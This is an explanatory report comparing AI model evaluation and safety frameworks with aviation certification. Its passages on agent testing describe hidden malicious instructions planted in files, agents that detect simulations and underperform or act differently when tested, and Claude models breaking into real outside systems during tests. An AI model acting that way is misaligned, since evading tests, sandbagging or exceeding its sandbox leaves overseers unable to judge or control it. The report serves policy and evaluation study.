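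Some advice exists on the excluded topics. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to a protocol for agent evaluations from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and to suggestions on uplift studies from RAND, a research institute. But these are the views of single organisations, while ten governments' institutes agreed on the July document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will work on further best practices, particularly for agents. Meanwhile, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

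### How much a score can prove

Even a valid, uncontaminated test gives an uncertain result, because its questions are only a sample of those the evaluator could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. People often confuse the two. A regulator usually cares about generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate precisely, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

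Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 independent questions correctly. The standard error, the usual measure of how far such a score would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that scores 80% or more. A model whose true accuracy is 82% would, by chance, score below 80% on about one test in five. If its developer could run five tests with fresh questions and submit the lowest score, the model would escape the duties about two times in three. The legislature could instead apply the duties whenever the interval reaches 80%, but then a model would have to score below about 74% to avoid them. Who should bear the uncertainty is not a question statistics can settle. Shrinking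 the margin to one point either way would take about 6,150 questions.

Good elicitation practice widens the interval, because it reserves some questions for the final run. If an evaluator with 200 questions reserves a quarter of them, only 50 count towards the reported score, and the interval around 80% widens to about 69–91%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. The interval calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same passage carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so the true interval is often wider.

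Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. This gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging of the same data, but required more assumptions. It also revealed differences that average scores don't show. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. A model tended to get the same table question right every time or wrong every time, while its answers to the logic questions varied more between attempts.

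Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. Inconsistency matters for safety because users can learn which tasks to keep away from an agent that always fails on the same 30%, but not from one that fails on a different 30% each time. The comment reports that in more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly.

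Rare failures are harder to rule out than average performance is to measure. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a safeguard and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 200 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

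An automated test can reach those numbers, but 30,000 rewordings of one request are not 30,000 independent trials. A study in which people spend days in a laboratory cannot run nearly that many. A target of 1 failure in 10,000 is also not especially strict, since a million dangerous requests would still produce about 100 failures. People who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works, rather than picking requests at random, so a clean record on random trials is fairly weak evidence of how well the safeguard will hold up against them.

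### The joint tests

The institutes have also tried testing models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a larger one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the language tests, which covered conversational models in languages including Cantonese and Telugu.

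The third exercise is the most informative, because it tried a kind of test that the later guidance leaves out. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports its results. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email or banking functions. Some tasks were openly malicious. Some were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. Others were harmless but vague enough that a careless agent could leak something. Human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models marked the attempts separately.

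The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. These rates were far below those in the earlier conversational tests, where some categories reached 99%, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. The institutes said they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to produce scores.

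The better of the two AI graders disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. By comparison, the sampling margin on a score of 46% from 156 tasks is about eight points either way. The graders were usually more lenient than the humans, though stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so their errors did not cancel out. The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example on whether an agent should pass if it sent a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation, and carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life.

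Each reported result came from a single run. For the fraud and leakage tasks, Singapore ran all of the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes to mark. This was not an interlaboratory study of the kind that ASTM requires, so the exercise gives no figure for how far two competent institutes' results would differ if each tested the same agent from scratch. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, found no later joint exercise.

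## Tests for dangerous capabilities: how a developer decides to release a model

The institutes' guidance leaves out most tests of dangerous capabilities, so developers design those tests themselves and decide what the results mean. Each developer does this under a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025 it used the policy to decide how to release its new model, Claude Opus 4, and published enough about the tests for outsiders to follow the decision.

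### The Claude Opus 4 decision

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under level 2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply level 3 if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

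Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested Opus 4 and chose its safety level. Staff tested several versions of the model during training. Some had no safety training, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. A strong result from any version counted. One internal team wrote up the findings, a second criticised them, and outside experts gave advice. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safety level.

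Most of the evidence on weapons concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, but gave the company only high-level results to protect secrets.

The main biological tests for level 3 were these:

| Kind of test | Threshold | Result for Opus 4 |
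|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial with human users | Acceptable if the model multiplies scores by 2.8 or less; significant extra risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| Probing by biosecurity experts | None; the experts wrote a judgement | Substantially more risk at some stages, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |
| 33 specialist knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat them on 17, about half |
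| Virology questions with images | Matches the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model had been |
| Four sets of laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Two long tasks for an AI agent | Below 50% rules the risk out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one, 72% on the other |

The results conflict. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. On one agent task, Opus 4 passed the score at which Anthropic had planned to treat the risk as present, and on the other it scored in the middle range that called for more testing. The virology questions no longer helped, because Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts and Anthropic had released it under level 2.

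The trial with human users came closest to measuring what Anthropic was worried about. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The first group averaged 25% and the second 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Those ranges don't overlap, so the model clearly helped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME much the same in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

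It was harder to tell whether the model helped too much. The ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, so read literally, the model passed. But at the extremes of the two margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds. Every participant also made critical errors, so even those who scored much higher did not produce a workable plan. A written plan is a weak proxy for a real attempt, which also takes practical skill, materials and persistence. Anthropic said it was unsure how help measured in a test translates into help in the real world.

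The figures of 2.8 and 5 came from Anthropic's own threat analysis. They lacked evidence comparable to that for the hair dryer limit, so another company could reasonably have chosen different numbers.

Anthropic ruled out the need for level 4 protections for Opus 4 but could not rule out the need for level 3, so it released the model with level 3 protections. It kept a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at level 2 after that model scored a ratio of 1.70 in the same trial. Anthropic called the Opus 4 decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed the model did not need them.

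Adding safeguards to Opus 4 was a sensible response to unclear test results, but it worked partly because Anthropic could still sell the model. If the only precaution had been to withhold it, that would have cost the company far more, and the people interpreting the results would have had a strong reason to conclude that the model was safe to release.

### Larger studies of human users

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists Anthropic as the only one that had reported a controlled trial with human users by July 2025.

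Two larger studies came out in February 2026. For one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. A trial with human users can therefore understate a model's capabilities, because many people do not use the model to its full potential.

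The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Novices attempted five tasks, with or without language models, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered their design in advance. One funder, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial addresses the main weakness of the Opus 4 trial, because participants had to do the work and not only describe it. Anthropic, which supported the trial, still called the evidence ambiguous.

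### How frameworks set thresholds

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will add safeguards or stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compare 12 frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Most of the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. They grade the danger in very different ways, as five of the 2025 versions show:

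| Developer | Grades | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm; Critical if it could open new ones | Safeguards at High; at Critical, a halt to development until safeguards meet a stricter standard |
| Anthropic | Safety levels, with level 4 and above undefined | Stricter protection against misuse and theft |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk | No release at high; no further development at critical |
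| Nvidia | A risk score from 1 to 5 | Sign-off by a business unit's leader at 4, and by a body such as the AI ethics committee at 5 |
| Naver | Low risk, risk identified, high risk | Restricted or delayed release in the middle grade; none at high risk |

A grade of "high" can have different consequences at different developers. OpenAI could release a model it had graded High if safeguards were in place, while Meta had to reduce the risk of a model it had graded high before releasing it.

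*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

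None of the 12 companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither said what chance of such an outcome it would tolerate. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

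Developers could also change some thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without protection, its own model would add little risk. This lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others, even if the reasoning is correct. xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework. Grok 4, which it released shortly before the final framework, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

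### Inconclusive tests in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because of the problem it had met with Opus 4. In the accompanying post, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company said that its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had added safeguards in such cases, but its uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to do the same.

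In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was in place by July, Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments.

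The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as level 3 for chemical and biological risks, but says it cannot follow all of the industry recommendations alone. The original policy went further, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, because it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic is more candid about its tests in the new version but harder to hold to account, because outsiders can check whether a company paused at a fixed threshold but can only disagree with its view that an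 argument was strong.

In practice, Anthropic still tends to add precautions when it is unsure. It gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological risks as the larger Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", one of the company's categories for these risks. It took a similar approach to models that might speed up AI research. In a February update, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for that capability, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway.

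OpenAI met the same problem in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework reserves the Critical grade in cybersecurity for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, noted that the framework gave no details of the tests and did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical models. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and adding monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

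OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests showed the model did meet the Critical threshold, the highest in the framework, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. On 3 September OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The Critical grade had slowed the release without preventing it, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also decided when the protections were good enough.

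### Escaped tests, suspicious models and shorter deadlines

Several tests of hacking ability in 2026 did real damage or came close to it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) discussed the Astra announcement alongside earlier cases of models working outside their test environments. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model targeted a real software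 project, though the institute said no harm resulted.

These cases make a model's behaviour in tests harder to interpret. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid elsewhere, or it may behave better because it suspects it is being watched. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when tested, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. When the British institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better conduct weaker evidence that they would be safe in real use. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

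Testers can prevent escapes by isolating the model. OpenAI restricted network access and set up isolated environments for Astra, and planned to recommend security controls to its outside testers. But an isolated network is less like a real target, so a model may recognise the test more easily. Isolation also makes tests more expensive, and the cheapest tests are no longer informative.

Developers also have little time for testing. Anthropic said that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The February 2026 trial, for example, measured help from models of mid-2025. Deadlines have affected developers' own tests as well. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, and it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Its system card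 for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI (2026) updated the system card with results from newer versions of some of its alignment tests.

### What the tests have caught

Despite these problems, the tests are fairly good at showing that one model is more dangerous than another. In Anthropic's trial with human users, Sonnet 3.7 multiplied scores by 1.53, Sonnet 4 by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. Deloitte's experts, who questioned the models directly, also found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree by chance. Developers can also use tests to show that a model is well below a threshold, as Anthropic did when it ruled out level 4 for Opus 4. The tests are least reliable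 for models close to a threshold, which is where developers most need them.

Astra is the best evidence that an early warning can be right. OpenAI tightened its security after the first tests were inconclusive, and later tests confirmed the danger. If OpenAI had waited for a conclusive result, staff would have kept working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

The tests also led to safeguards that would probably have come later without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures for Opus 4, which the company had begun preparing before it knew whether any model would need them. Separate AI systems screened users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. The company offered rewards to people who found ways around the screening. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including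 limits on outgoing data to slow down a thief and a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). When staff repeated their simple biology requests with the new protections on, the system blocked every harmful answer, though a determined attacker would try harder than the staff did.

OpenAI followed a similar course. In 2025, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High and was preparing safeguards. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI then classed ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would seriously help novices. They also report that attempts to get around safeguards now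 succeed less often, but still at a relatively high rate.

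## Aircraft: numerical safety targets and agreed ways to meet them

Unlike the AI companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, aviation regulators have stated for decades how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers the systems of large passenger aircraft, from hydraulics to flight software, and Europe has a closely matching rule with the same number. Both rules require failures with worse effects to be rarer.

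The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to the rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Guideline rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May be "probable" | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "Remote" | 1 in 100,000 or less |
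| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | 1 in a billion or less |

The regulation states its safety targets only in words. The numerical targets are in the guide, which does not bind manufacturers, and the FAA treats meeting them as evidence of safety but not as proof. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, the design is unacceptable even if the calculated rate is below one in a billion. The regulation also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so designers have to assume that any one part will fail, however reliable it is.

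### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were writing requirements for Concorde. They put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide, explains that it seemed reasonable not to let new designs do worse than that. The limit for all system failures together was therefore

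10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in ten million.

This total was hard to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it without analysing every system together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion.

Only the first step is based on accident records. The figure of one tenth was a rough estimate, and the figure of one hundred was a convenient assumption. Still, the result gave each engineering team a limit to work to, and the FAA says it has kept the values because safety in service has been acceptable.

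The limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each failure separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of ever happening in that fleet. But if a hundred different failures were all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be 7.5. The FAA says the numerical limits are not goals for the accident rate.

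Regulators of frontier AI could easily copy the severity scale, but not the method used to derive the numerical targets, because that method started from a known accident rate that people were willing to tolerate.

### How a manufacturer shows that it complies

For hardware, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures should occur, rather than flying an aircraft for a billion hours to see whether it fails. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the limit.

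That calculation assumes that the crew notices the first failure. Suppose instead that the backup pump can fail without the crew noticing, and that mechanics check it every 100 hours. On average, there is then a 1 in 2,000 chance that the backup has already failed when the main pump fails. The rate of double failure rises to about five in a billion hours, so the design misses the target even though the pumps are the same. It would also miss the target if one event, such as a fire, could disable both pumps.

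The FAA's latest revision of the rule mainly addresses silent failures of this kind. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier regulations allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a silent failure could combine with a second failure to cause an accident. Manufacturers must now eliminate silent failures where practical and limit how long the rest can go unnoticed.

The rule doesn't tell manufacturers how to do the analysis, so most use documents written by industry committees. The engineering society SAE International publishes ARP4754, which describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761, which describes the safety assessment. Engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, grade the severity of the effect, and trace which combinations of faults could produce it. The grade determines how rare the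 failure must be and how much work the manufacturer must do to show that it is.

These documents are accepted means of compliance, which means the FAA has said in advance that it considers their methods valid if correctly applied. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore be fairly confident that the FAA will accept its approach. A manufacturer can also propose another method, and the FAA advises agreeing on it early. California's SB 1047 gave developers no such assurance for following outside guidance.

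Even in aviation, some risks can't be reliably quantified. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirements because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also says that nobody can yet assign a credible probability to pilot errors. When there is too little data on a new kind of system, the manufacturer can build in extra margin and collect the data in service.

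### Software is judged by how carefully people wrote it

Software does not wear out, but if it contains a mistake, every copy will fail when the triggering conditions occur. A second computer running the same program therefore gives no protection against that mistake, and engineers have no measured failure rate to multiply. Testing cannot supply one either, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

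Engineers also cannot test every situation. The FAA explains that in a complex system, they may not even be able to list all the possible states. In *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), the FAA already warned that growing complexity made some failures hard to judge from conventional analysis, tests and historical data.

The industry's answer is to control the way people develop the software. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the standards body RTCA, is the current version of a document that dates from the early 1980s. It assigns each program a level according to the worst failure it could contribute to:

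| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must link each piece of code to a written requirement and each requirement to tests. They must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains. At the higher levels, more of the checking must be done by someone other than the author.

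The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a warning might sound if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, or if the crew presses a test button. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters. Twenty conditions would have more than a million combinations but require a minimum of only about 21 tests.

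No experiment has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The case for DO-178C rests on engineering judgement and a long record of use, so on this point aviation is closer to frontier AI than its numerical target makes it seem. But DO-178C is far more demanding than the general management standards for AI. An auditor can check the files to see whether a requirement has a test, and the standard requires more work for software that could do more harm.

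### Special conditions: the Boeing 787's batteries

When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA can write a rule for that design alone, called a special condition. The law requires the feature to be "novel or unusual". The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries show how this works and how it can go wrong.

Boeing applied for a certificate for the 787 in March 2003. The battery rules at the time were written for lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion batteries hold more energy for their weight, but they can overheat if overcharged, and the liquid inside them is flammable. The FAA proposed special conditions in April 2007, took comments, and adopted them that October.

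Most of the nine requirements stated a result without saying how to test for it. For example, the design had to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure, and the charging system had to prevent overheating. RTCA's standard for lithium batteries in aircraft did not appear until 2008, so the FAA had acted before the industry agreed on a test. Boeing and its suppliers devised their own tests and analyses. The FAA accepted them and certified the 787 in August 2011.

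In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another battery overheated on a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States, and other regulators did the same.

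The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that damage from a short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery had spread to neighbouring cells. During development, Boeing had driven a nail into a cell, seen smoke but no fire, and assumed that the damage would stay in one cell. The NTSB faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this failure.

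The special conditions had identified the right hazard, but the evidence that the battery met them was faulty. A test standard would have supplied sound evidence. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside, a repair that did not depend on finding out why the first cell had failed. Flights resumed that April.

In 2014, the NTSB also asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers using new technology identify and justify the assumptions, data and methods in their safety assessments. The FAA says its 2024 guide addresses this request.

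That delay is fairly typical. An advisory group recommended consistent safety criteria for all aircraft systems in May 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted them in January 2020 and the FAA in August 2024. In the meantime, the FAA used special conditions, among other tools, for new flight-control technology. Without the power to set special conditions, it would have had to refuse new designs or certify them under rules that did not fit.

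### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst recent failure of the system involved conventional technology. The 737 MAX, certified in 2017, was an update of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software read the aircraft's angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

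That sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both times, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Section 25.1309 forbids a design in which a single failure is catastrophic. But Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That grade allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. When Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, it reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that caused it. Its test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that the sensor failure set off in both accidents.

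The software did what its requirements specified. DO-178C works much better for finding code that departs from its requirements than for finding requirements that are wrong. Boeing assigned the severity grade, which was the most important judgement in the process because it determined how much scrutiny everything else received.

The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training crews would need. Even with a good estimate of the risk, the FAA did too little. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

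Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the nose gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020, Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Congress also told the agency to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guide carries out that instruction. Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond in time, using simulators or flight tests in complicated cases. If pilots can't do so, the manufacturer has to change the design or the task. The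 guide still lets a manufacturer rely on the crew once it has shown that they can, so the approach depends on testing the right scenario.

### Machine learning has no accepted method yet

Manufacturers want to use machine learning for jobs that conventional software does badly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. But a developer cannot trace a trained model in the way DO-178C calls for. In conventional software, a developer can trace a requirement to lines of code that one person wrote and another person can read. A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data, and no particular number inside the model corresponds to a particular requirement.

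SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee first published an analysis of why the existing standards do not work for AI, and has since been writing a new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports that the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

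The first edition will have taken more than seven years of work but will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It also stops at level C, so a manufacturer cannot use it for a system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee plans to cover other machine-learning techniques in a second edition.

EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it would at first limit how critical an AI system could be and would not allow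 safety-related systems to keep learning in operation.

In June, EASA (2026) published a draft paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that work with no person present. For now, the agency relies heavily on human oversight. But in a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) gave a warning that the MAX accidents support: placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and people may trust a system too much or too little.

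The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its *Technical Discipline*, a page on its work in machine learning, says assuring the safety of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned in 2024 to ask applicants to disclose early any use of AI, and said it would take part in these projects directly because of their "novel or unusual nature". That wording is close to the legal test for a special condition, which lets the FAA approve individual systems before a general standard exists.

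Machine-learning systems in aircraft are also easier to test than frontier models. EASA expects applicants to declare a system's purpose and operating conditions, and to show that its training data represent those conditions. If a system uses a camera to spot other aircraft, engineers can describe its task and recognise a wrong answer. Frontier models, however, are sold for almost any purpose, and their dangerous uses are often ones that the developer has forbidden.

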